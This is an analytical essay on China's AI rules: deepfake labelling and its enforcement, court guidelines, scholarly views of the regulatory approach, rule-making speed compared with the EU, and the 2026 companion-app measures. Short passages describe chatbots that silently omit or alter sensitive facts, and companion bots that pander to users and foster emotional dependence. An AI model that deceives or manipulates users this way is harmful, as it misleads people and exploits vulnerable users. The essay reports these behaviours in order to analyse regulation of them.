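Copying makes a video harder still to trace. When Douyin identifies a synthetic video, it writes its own name and number into the metadata, which the next platform can read. But the file keeps details only of the latest platform, so an upload to Weibo replaces Douyin's entry. If the producer's code and item number survive, the police can go to the face-swap app, look up the item and find a verified phone number. Otherwise, they have to start from the account that posted the video. The police can evidently trace people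 in some cases, since most of the people in the 14 published cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. The system seems better at finding careless users after they post a video than at warning viewers when someone more careful posts one.

### Actions against unlabelled content

Enforcement of the labelling rules began within three months of their start date. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 regulators reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Some of the content was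 false, including invented incidents and impersonations of public figures.

In the best-known case, the CAC announced on 28 April 2026 that inspectors had found ineffective labelling in three products from ByteDance, Douyin's parent company. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, identifies them as the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang, and the AI content generation platform Jimeng. According to gmt8press' English version of the CAC's notice, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the texts breached included the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures.

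Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings. They also penalised those responsible, though Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details. A CAC official said there was no room for compromise on labels, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). But the measures had been in force for almost eight months by then, and ByteDance is among the companies best able to comply. If its video editor still had faulty labels, smaller companies' products probably did too.

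Regulators have treated at least one small company more harshly. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a company in Sichuan that offered chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. The company added no visible labels or metadata, left its exported files unlabelled, and skipped a required security assessment. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. The case shows that inspectors look inside files, but the skipped assessment makes it hard to tell how much the missing labels contributed to the penalty.

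### What the removal counts leave out

The largest figures come from the CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications. On 2 September 2026, the CAC reported that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. Its notice is about the campaign's second phase, but it describes the totals as cumulative, so it is unclear whether they include the first phase.

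These are mostly not labelling cases. The notice describes seven kinds of violation:

- vulgar AI remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, which it calls "digital slop"
- fake disaster scenes and other false information
- impersonation of public figures
- violent or vulgar content
- content that harms minors, such as disturbing cartoons
- software that runs fake accounts and imitates human commenters
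- AI apps with sexual content

None of the seven is a missing label as such. Labelling a vulgar remake of *Journey to the West* "AI-generated" would not have made it acceptable. The notice mentions labels only when it reports that Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had tightened their labelling.

The earlier totals are also hard to compare. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 removed over 960,000 items and closed nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The 2026 notice reports almost six times as many items. Chinese users may have posted far more harmful AI content, platforms may have detected more of it, or officials may have counted more kinds of content over a longer period. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) says 98,000 accounts were removed,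 in a summary tagged "AI generated". Those accounts may overlap with those in the other totals.

Even a consistent series of figures would lack totals to compare them against. Judging whether the rules work would require knowing how much AI content people post, how much of it is labelled, and how many viewers a fake reaches before a platform removes it. It would also help to know how many lawful posts platforms delete by mistake, especially because the campaign's targets include "vulgar" content and a platform risks more by leaving a post up than by removing it.

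Yu's article has the same weakness. He reports that major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the system's first four months and gave users over a billion labelled files, while platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added warnings to more than 220 million items. Most of the 150 billion items were probably chatbot replies that never left the app. The 220 million figure is more relevant, but it does not measure how many AI-generated posts went without a warning.

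### Audits of labels on social media

Outside researchers can estimate the missing share by collecting posts and checking them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) did this for Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Drowning in AI Slop*. No equivalent seems to have been published for Douyin, Weibo or other platforms in mainland China, so the results are only an indirect guide to Chinese practice. The law also differs, because EU law lists labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks, while Article 6 of the Chinese measures requires them directly.

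The researchers gathered 10,722 posts by searching for words like "flood", "war" and "deepfake", and examined a random sample of 500 by hand. Only 33% of the posts they identified as deepfakes on risky subjects carried a label from the platform. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as generated only when they could see clear signs of it, so the figures leave out the most convincing fakes.

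They also ran a test that resembles the face-swapped video's path from creation to upload. In September 2026 they made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them from empty accounts with standard settings. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals of their origin. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled the largest share, 14 of 17, while X labelled 7 of 17.

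Three of the tools came from Chinese companies that are subject to the labelling measures in China. Platforms labelled five of seven uploads from CapCut and three of four from Alibaba's video model, HappyHorse. They labelled only one of seven from Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, although the Kling files carried both metadata and a visible watermark. A mark is of little use if the receiving platform does not read it, and China's single mandatory format is designed to solve this problem, at least among Chinese companies. It may well give Douyin an advantage over X here.

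Rijsbosch and colleagues also report a finding less favourable to the Chinese design. When they downloaded their posts again, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. The signals that survived were ones that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. Google's is a watermark in the content itself, whereas China's standard requires only metadata. Chinese platforms must by law keep and update the metadata, but that duty ends when someone moves a video to a foreign platform or records it off a screen. Yu's article lists watermarks among the techniques that the CAC wants to improve next.

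Older audits suggest that automatic labelling is recent. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used automated agents to help publish AI content. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts, and TikTok had labelled 1%. A system that depends on creators' declarations works for people who don't want to deceive anyone, so it doesn't address the deceptive users the drafters were worried about.

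### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels can also fail to help people even when they are present. The official Chinese evidence is a survey of internet users by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, one month after the rules took effect. According to Yu, 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. The committee was asking about a system that includes its own guidance documents. More importantly, people's opinion of a label is poor evidence of what they believe after watching a labelled video.

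Experiments test that more directly, with mixed results. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several studies which found that labels tell people where content came from and can help counter misinformation, and others which found that labels do not cancel out the harmful effects of AI-generated content. Labels can also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI, and can make misleading AI content more believable when it has no label.

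The last effect is the most awkward for China's system, because viewers who expect AI content to carry a label may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. Each correct label then makes the fakes that a platform misses slightly more credible. This would hardly matter if platforms labelled nearly all fakes, but it could matter a lot at a rate like the 33% in the audit. The Chinese category of "suspected" content may reduce the problem, since it lets platforms warn viewers without being certain. No experiment in the review appears to have compared the three Chinese wordings.

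Labels also show how someone made a video but not whether it is true, so a cartoon cat and a forged confession get the same notice. In some studies, people engaged less with labelled posts, which gives honest creators a reason not to declare their use of AI.

Real footage can also be wrongly described as AI-generated. In another of the police cases from August 2026, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a car company had used AI to generate its official video of a drifting manoeuvre. The labelling system could not have settled this, because it marks synthetic content but does not prove that a recording is genuine.

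### The Supreme People's Court guidelines

Labels do little to protect a person whose face or voice someone has copied, because a correctly labelled sexual deepfake still does harm. On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued guidelines on when AI-generated content leads to legal liability. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that nobody may create or distribute a recognisable digital replica of another person's face or voice without consent. Using a replica to spread false claims or damage someone's reputation can bring further liability.

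This gives the car executive in the example a claim against the man who made the video, a claim that Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules does not spell out. The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in April 2024, in China's first case on an AI-generated voice, that recreating an identifiable voice without consent can infringe the speaker's rights. Under the new guidelines, victims can also ask for an injunction before the case ends if waiting could cause harm that would be hard to repair.

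Under the guidelines, a business that uses algorithms to charge people different prices for the same product "without reasonable justification" may also be liable if consumers suffer harm. The regular customer who paid 26 yuan for noodles could therefore sue, but few people would go to court over 4 yuan, and "reasonable" is no clearer here than in Article 21 of the recommendation rules.

The court divided responsibility for false chatbot output between the company and the user. A provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its system has produced content that infringes a person's rights. A user who deliberately steers a system into producing such content can also be liable. Because the provider's liability begins with a complaint, it has little reason to search for false statements about people in advance. Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules does require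 providers to review what their systems produce, but the databases they must keep for this purpose are used to identify known unlawful and negative content. An invented criminal record for an ordinary person is unlikely to be in one.

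## The main views of what these rules achieve

The same rules give users the right to delete the tags an app keeps on them and require the content on the app's front page to reflect "mainstream value orientations". Scholars and rights organisations disagree about how to interpret them. Some see a government learning to oversee a new technology, others see censorship in the name of safety, and a third group thinks the government is mainly trying to help its AI companies. Critics also object that the rules do not cover the state's own AI.

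### Learning to regulate one application at a time

Sheehan argues that the rules help officials learn about the industry they regulate. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little that the companies resorted to metaphors and simple language. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials get to know the main people in the industry and discover what they don't understand, and can then train or hire staff to fill the gaps. Narrow rules make this manageable because officials only have to understand one group of products at a time. He calls this approach "vertical" and contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which tries to cover all uses of AI in one law.

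A narrow rule can also create tools that officials reuse. The recommendation rules set up the algorithm registry, with its standard disclosures and self-assessment report. The CAC then told companies to file in the same registry under the deep synthesis rules, and later under the generative AI measures. Sheehan calls the registry a kind of "regulatory scaffolding". He argues that a ministry can add a question to an existing form much more easily than it can build a disclosure system from nothing. He says the information companies file today may turn out to be useful, but does not claim that it already is.

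The government also corrects its rules by issuing new ones. Regulators finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules covered only services provided over the internet, and their labels suited fake videos better than a chatbot's essays. By April 2023 the CAC had published draft measures. The overlap between sets of rules burdens companies, some of which have had to make more than five filings for a single app. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators accept the confusion as part of regulating a technology that changes quickly.

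*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) compares the registry with the government's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Officials slowly came to understand the industry and tightened their controls until they had what they wanted, even though observers had often called those attempts futile. The precedent suggests that Chinese regulators can master a technology by regulating it, but in that case they used what they learned for censorship.

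Sheehan responds that the same regulatory tools can serve different purposes. Disclosure requirements, audits and performance standards can support controls on speech or democratic oversight of automated decisions. A foreign government could copy the registry without copying China's list of forbidden subjects.

Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, argues for regulating quickly. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026), an article for the state-run *China Daily*, describes a series of quick responses to problems that were already visible. Opaque recommendation algorithms led to the 2022 rules, and realistic fakes led to the deep synthesis rules. The latest example is a set of 2026 measures on AI companions and other systems that imitate human conversation. Because users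 may become emotionally dependent on these systems, providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI and give extra protection to vulnerable groups, such as children and the elderly.

On this view, a government can act before it settles on a definition of AI. It can intervene where a risk appears, try a tool such as labelling, and refine it later, as China did with its 2025 labelling measures. Zhang Linghan expects this process to lead eventually to a comprehensive law.

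Two features she counts as strengths matter a great deal for AI safety. The rules respond to "concrete and observable risks" rather than hypothetical future ones. The 2023 measures also mainly regulate the services people use, which leaves companies room to develop the underlying models. Anyone who worries that a model might one day help build a biological weapon would probably want regulators to examine the model itself before the risk was observable.

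### Safety as political control

Critics concerned with human rights focus on what the Chinese government means by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the name of the self-assessment that companies file, can mean either safety or security. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argue that AI safety in China means that AI must serve "core socialist values" and state stability. The government has made AI safety part of its overall national security doctrine, alongside political and economic risks.

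Ryan and colleagues describe the filing system as a pre-approval system that keeps politically unacceptable models from the public. If they are right, it does what its designers wanted. They point to a test set that a Fudan University laboratory and a standards institute built to check models against the safety requirements. The test set classifies a question about planning a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

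The report, which the Human Rights Foundation funded, acknowledges that democracies have also done harm with AI, for example through biased predictive policing and wrongful claims for welfare debts. It argues that the crucial difference is intent, because harm in democracies usually comes from neglect or weak oversight, whereas the Chinese government deliberately builds political control into the system.

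They also report that because the law makes companies responsible for censoring their own services, smaller companies buy censorship software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This gives some of China's most capable technology companies a commercial reason to make censorship cheaper and faster.

Generative AI may also make censorship harder to notice. A chatbot can answer a question fluently while leaving out or changing the sensitive part, without the visible gap that a deleted post can leave. The ASPI report calls this "informational gaslighting". Its lead author, Fergus Ryan, discusses the report in an interview with the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

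Another part of the argument is about who gets to judge an algorithm. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with "model cards", short documents that some developers publish about their models. Model cards are written for both experts and laypeople, and usually show whether a model works equally well for different groups. In China, citizens see only the short public summary of a filing and "are not invited to evaluate bias". The government decides what counts as a risk, so the Communist Party has the final say. This objection would stand even if officials usually judged well, because people outside the government would lack the information to challenge a bad decision.

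This view is compatible with Zhang Linghan's account of how quickly China acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits China alone with writing new rules for every wave of AI as it appeared, but criticizes the duties in the same passage for serving the state's control of content and says that "the individual's recourse is thin".

### Leniency as industrial policy

Most of these critics and defenders agree that the rules are demanding. In early 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argued that recent Chinese AI legislation was strict about information but lenient about most other things. In her view, the legislation gave the public little protection and mainly helped the industry grow.

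Angela Zhang's reasoning draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams. People are usually thought to obey a law because they fear punishment or feel a duty to comply. McAdams added that a law also conveys information about what people in power want and gives everyone a common point to coordinate around. Zhang thinks these effects are especially strong in China, where policy often overrides the letter of the law. Regulators and judges have wide discretion and answer to their superiors, so they look to each new text for clues about how hard to press companies.

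A change between a draft and the final version is a particularly credible clue, because several ministries have usually bargained over it. Her main example is the generative AI measures, whose final version was much milder than the CAC's draft.

| Issue | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what the AI produces | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate measures |
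| A model that produces illegal content | Providers must fine-tune it within three months to prevent a repeat | No three-month deadline |
| Conduct by users that providers must act on | Includes breaches of commercial and social ethics | Illegal activity only |
| Response to such users | Suspend or end the service | A warning or limits on functions may be enough |

The final version also spelled out the exemption for AI that companies and research institutes do not offer to the public. Angela Zhang concluded that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted tighter control. This message mattered to investors because a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar, identified in a footnote as Zhang Linghan, who said that failing to develop AI is the biggest threat to national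 security. Zhang Linghan evidently saw no conflict between responsive regulation and rapid growth.

Angela Zhang argues that the Chinese government has too many interests in the AI industry to regulate it strictly. It makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American restrictions on chip exports have made it more eager for these companies to succeed.

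Other research supports parts of this account. Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely on financial support rather than coercion to bring AI companies into line with Beijing's aims. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each algorithm registered in the filing system, ten times the maximum fine under the recommendation rules.

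Angela Zhang sees the danger as the government reacting too late. In Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview about her book on Chinese technology regulation, she explained that information can move slowly up the hierarchy, so regulators tend to wait until a problem has become serious, when changing course is difficult. In her paper, she cites the handling of Covid-19 and the property crackdown as examples.

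She doesn't accuse the Chinese government of ignoring AI risks. She expects it to act decisively once a danger is clear, since failure would damage its legitimacy. But many AI risks are uncertain until something goes wrong, and by then it could be "too late" to reverse or limit the harm.

Her paper mainly covers the generative AI measures and laws that cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have passed. It predates the labelling measures and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Tougher enforcement since then does not necessarily contradict her, because in the interview she described Chinese regulation as cycles of easing and tightening.

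### The state's own AI

The rules are aimed at companies and the people who use their services. The algorithm registry was not designed to cover the police, the courts or the army, which also use AI. Pi and colleagues compare it with Britain's register, which has nearly the opposite scope because it covers algorithms that central government uses.

Ryan and colleagues describe how the Chinese government uses AI at each stage of criminal justice, from policing to prisons. Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft routine paperwork. The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, published an article on their report, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, which objects that a common definition of AI safety leaves out protection from abuse by governments. If safety includes such protection, rules that bind only companies and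 their users leave out the government, which may be the most powerful user of AI.

In *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI*, a 2023 opinion article for Fox News, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote that China regulated commercial AI strictly but did not regulate its army's use of AI. She thought the United States had done the reverse, with published rules for autonomous weapons and almost none for chatbots.

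Cronin mainly wanted to persuade the United States to regulate its own companies, and nobody seems to have developed her point into a general account of what China's civilian rules achieve. Her point works better as an objection. Defenders of the rules can reasonably reply that regulations on internet services were never meant to govern an army, but the objection still counts against anyone who infers from China's detailed AI rules that its most dangerous AI must be supervised.

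Some rules do cover the state's civilian use of AI. In guidelines translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the CAC warns government offices against adopting AI models carelessly but also encourages them to use AI to make surveillance more effective. Much less is public about the armed forces, and Oxford Analytica notes that a lack of transparency makes China's military AI capabilities difficult to assess. No framework for military use is visible, which could mean that the armed forces have no rules or that they do not publish them.

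### How one text can fit several descriptions

The arguments about learning, control and leniency can each be partly true, because different people shaped the same texts for different reasons. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced individual provisions to their origins. Both the recommendation and the deep synthesis rules began with the party's concern about online content. The news app Toutiao let an algorithm choose stories, which threatened the party's ability to set a single national narrative. Popular face-swap videos later drew officials' attention to deepfakes.

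Other groups then widened the rules. Sociologists and journalists drew attention to delivery riders, and within a year of the public outcry the draft included protections for workers. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded more threatening. Chen and Xu, who studied Chinese rules on content and the protection of minors, likewise argue that the state, companies and society produce the norms together, rather than the state driving them alone.

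The accounts of Sheehan, the ASPI researchers and Angela Zhang can all accurately describe the same filing. Suppose a company in Shenzhen has to register the algorithm behind a new video generator because the product could influence public opinion. Its self-assessment probably explains how it blocks forbidden content. The official who reads the filing learns which datasets the company used and something about how such products work. The city may then subsidize the company.

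They would be more likely to disagree about what happens next if, for example, a later model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. Sheehan's argument implies that the CAC could add a question about hacking to a form that companies already complete. If Ryan and colleagues are right, officials would presumably care most about whether the model threatened the party's rule. Angela Zhang would expect officials to hear about the problem late, hesitate to burden an industry they want to promote, and react forcefully after an attack.

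These expectations can overlap. *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes the rules as reactive and laxly enforced, but predicts that the government will step in when a company or its product challenges the party's control.

### Five questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

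- **Does speed help?** Zhang Linghan thinks fast, targeted rules let a government keep pace with technology. But a government can issue rules quickly and still be slow to notice a danger that they don't cover, which is what Angela Zhang fears.
- **What do regulators learn?** Sheehan's argument depends on officials understanding more with each round of filings and using the registry to ask better questions. If they only collect paperwork, the scaffolding supports nothing.
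- **What does the public learn?** If the published summaries reveal little, people must trust the government's judgement of an algorithm. Sheehan and Du's objection would be weaker if journalists and researchers could find out enough from other sources to check it.
- **Does content control prepare regulators for dangerous capabilities?** The CAC can already demand information and stop a launch, and it could use the same powers against a model that helps with cyberattacks. However, staff who have learned to recognise forbidden speech may not know how to test for hacking skills or for attempts to evade human control.
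- **What do the rules reveal about military AI?** Cronin's contrast suggests very little. A filing might still tell the CAC something useful if the same model also had a military use, but foreign governments would not see the full filing.

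## Whether fast rule-making produces better oversight

The CAC published a draft of the recommendation rules on 27 August 2021, and the final rules came into force 186 days later. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act into force. Zhang Linghan counts speed among the strengths of China's approach, but the 186 days were only the last stage of a process that began almost five years earlier. Whether a quick rule improves oversight depends a good deal on what officials do before the draft appears and after the rule takes effect.

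### From scandal to rule

Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to a magazine interview. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that his news app Toutiao simply matched people with stories that interested them and did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that algorithms made such editors more necessary. In September 2017 its website published articles on three consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms over vulgar content, "information cocoons" and copyright.

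Officials acted against recommendation apps before there was a rule on algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance product, a joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public. These punishments worked on ByteDance, but they gave other companies little idea of what a lawful recommendation algorithm would look like.

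The deep synthesis rules began with a viral clip from February 2019, in which a user called "Face Change Bro" put the face of the actress Yang Mi on another actress in a scene from a 1994 television series. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature announced a civil code amendment against using technology to fabricate someone's likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most popular download in Apple's Chinese app store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on fabricated video and audio. In December the CAC issued another rule requiring platforms to intervene manually in their lists of hot topics.

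Most of the main ideas in the later rules were therefore already in force, in a cruder form, by early 2020. Sheehan thinks the November rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao, and finds their scope and labelling duties vague.

Meanwhile, the CAC was learning how the technology worked. In early 2019 it arranged for an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, led by a think tank under the industry ministry. The committee held workshops with universities and platforms, drafted a pledge for companies and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe their tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Shi Lin, who led this work, went on to head a committee on AI safety and security that the same alliance founded in September 2023. Anyone who wants early warning of Chinese safety rules should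 probably follow groups like this one.

The pandemic slowed the work in the first half of 2020. That December, the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of subjects that needed regulation. The CAC gives this instruction as its first reason for writing the deep synthesis rules in its explanation of the draft, which Creemers (2022) reproduces in Chinese in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*.

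A bureau inside the CAC then wrote each text with outside help. More than a hundred experts may advise on a single rule, and some draft parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, the ministries, the public, and then the ministries again. For the recommendation rules, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives the deadline for public comments as 26 September 2021, 30 days after publication. The CAC's leadership approved the final version on 16 November, 51 days after that deadline, according to the order reproduced with DigiChina's translation of the final text. Technical standards and campaigns later supplied the detail, as they did for labels and delivery algorithms.

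People outside the government can add their own concerns to the rules. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the 2020 article on delivery riders had led to the provisions on workers. In July 2021, a month before the draft, seven agencies had already told delivery platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The idea for the registry is older. After a student died in 2016 following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a register of algorithms. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

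The riders themselves had much less success in drawing attention to their grievances. Police often detained strike leaders, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser while officials were preparing rules to address the same grievances. A government that responds quickly to public anger but arrests some of the people who express it will learn about some problems late.

### Five rules and the EU's AI Act

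| Text | Public draft | Signed | In force | Days from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Labelling measures | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 352 |
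| Companion measures | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |

The five Chinese texts took a combined 1,211 days, almost exactly as long as the AI Act. The CAC wrote the fastest one in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The labelling measures took the longest, but about half of that time came after the signing, when companies had to build the labels into their products.

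The table exaggerates the gap partly because it counts from a published draft. Measured from the first public alarm, the recommendation rules took more than five years and the deep synthesis rules almost four. The AI Act also serves a different purpose, because it is a general AI law and China has not yet passed one.

The table also makes the EU look faster than it was, because most of the AI Act's duties did not apply when it came into force. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The first of these duties will therefore apply more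 than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. One reason for such delays is that detailed duties need technical standards. China's labelling duty also needed a standard, but China put the duty into force first and supplied the standard two and a half years later.

AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, allow a closer comparison because China and the EU have both written rules for them. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, reports that the European Commission proposed its EU KIDS Act, with duties for companion apps that minors can use, on 17 September 2026. China's measures had been in force for two months by then. Roeingh also finds the AI Act poorly suited to companions. Its ban on manipulation applies only when someone can trace significant harm to a particular decision, whereas dependence on a chatbot builds up gradually.

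Yet a European regulator was the first to act against a companion app. In April 2025, eight months before the CAC published a draft rule, Italy's data protection authority fined the operator of Replika €5 million under the EU's general data protection law for an inadequate privacy notice and ineffective age checks. A regulator can act sooner when a broad law already covers part of a problem than when it must first write a new rule, even if it writes that rule quickly.

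### How the CAC can move so fast

To issue its rules, the CAC needed only a meeting of its own leadership and the consent of the ministries that co-signed them, while the AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

A departmental rule probably saves the CAC more time by letting it proceed before there is agreement on AI as a whole than by avoiding a vote. A Chinese law can evidently pass quickly once the leadership has agreed on it. China's Standing Committee reviewed a draft law against cross-border corruption on 25 August 2026, according to the *People's Daily*, and passed it 73 days later, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

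The CAC also does not have to write each rule from scratch, because it fills in details under existing laws and can build on its earlier rules. Article 1 of the labelling measures, translated as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), lists the recommendation and deep synthesis rules among their legal bases. A narrow subject also keeps the bargaining manageable. For example, the CAC could regulate face-swapping without anyone first having to decide how AI should work in hospitals.

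Open-ended wording also saves time. Several ministries can sign a ban on "unreasonable" price differences without agreeing on which differences are unreasonable. The platform and whichever official inspects it have that argument later. Some of the speed therefore comes from postponing work, and the time it took to regulate delivery algorithms should include the years between the 2022 article on delivery riders and the specific commitments of 2026.

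### What changes between draft and final text

| Rule and subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: explanations | Users who believe an algorithm greatly affects them may demand an explanation and a remedy | The provider must explain and bear legal liability where an algorithm has a major influence |
| Recommendation: off switch | Other laws supply any penalty | The rules themselves provide a fine |
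| Recommendation: highest fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Recommendation: clearer ranking rules | Required | Encouraged |
| Deep synthesis: filing | All providers | Public-opinion services and technical supporters |
| Deep synthesis: conspicuous label | All the listed services | Only where content might confuse or mislead |
| Deep synthesis: fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own |
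| Companions: scope | Emotional interaction | "Sustained" emotional interaction, with exemptions |

Consultation clearly changes the texts, sometimes strengthening protections for users and sometimes weakening them. The final recommendation rules added a fine for platforms that don't let users turn recommendations off, but dropped users' right to demand a remedy. Under the draft, users had a right to an explanation if they believed an algorithm had harmed them. The final text requires the algorithm's influence to be "major" but doesn't say who decides that, and in practice the platform will usually decide first.

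The competition authority's arrival also had mixed results. Sheehan thinks the authority was probably responsible for the new article against monopolistic uses of algorithms. But the draft had specifically banned "self-preferencing", where a platform ranks its own products above its rivals', and the final text has only general language on unfair competition.

The final deep synthesis rules are mostly less strict on companies than the draft. The filing duty in Article 19, as published by CYRILLA, an archive of laws on digital rights, is narrower. The final version also drops the draft's requirement that providers stop distributing unlabelled content until it is labelled, although Article 9 of the recommendation rules already contained a similar duty. But it adds a ban on removing labels and extends security assessments to tools that might affect "the nation's image".

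It is much harder to find out who asked for each change. Sheehan notes that most of the process is private, and he had to infer the competition authority's role from its signature. The best-documented case of company influence came before there was a draft. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term Chinese state media had never used before. The report also described many harmless uses, such as image enhancement. The CAC adopted the friendlier name and a definition wide enough to cover those uses, so the report may also have broadened the law.

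### The companion measures

The measures on human-like AI services are the newest example of the method. Five agencies issued them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins: the CAC, the state planning agency, the industry and police ministries and the competition authority. Consultation on the draft lasted 29 days, from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a heated discussion about the draft among Chinese AI specialists.

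The draft, as quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, covered any AI service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with the public. That might have included a polite customer service bot. The final version requires "sustained" emotional interaction, and exempts customer service, work assistance, education and research that do not involve it. According to MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026), the agencies described their approach as "prudent and inclusive".

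Roeingh sets out what the measures require of a companion app:

- It may not pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their relationships with real people (Article 8).
- If a user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).
- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and users under 14 need a parent's consent (Article 14).
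- The app must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use (Article 18), and may not keep talking to stop them from leaving (Article 19).
- The provider must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users (Article 22).

The ban on pandering is the most interesting of these for AI safety. As Roeingh points out, it concerns a pattern in how the system behaves, and a chatbot could break it without producing one forbidden sentence. A content filter cannot detect that, so somebody has to examine long conversations and judge whether the model is encouraging dependence. This is closer to the tests that safety researchers run than to a search for banned words. The CAC has shown that it can write a duty of this kind, but nobody has yet published evidence that its inspectors can check whether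 companies comply.

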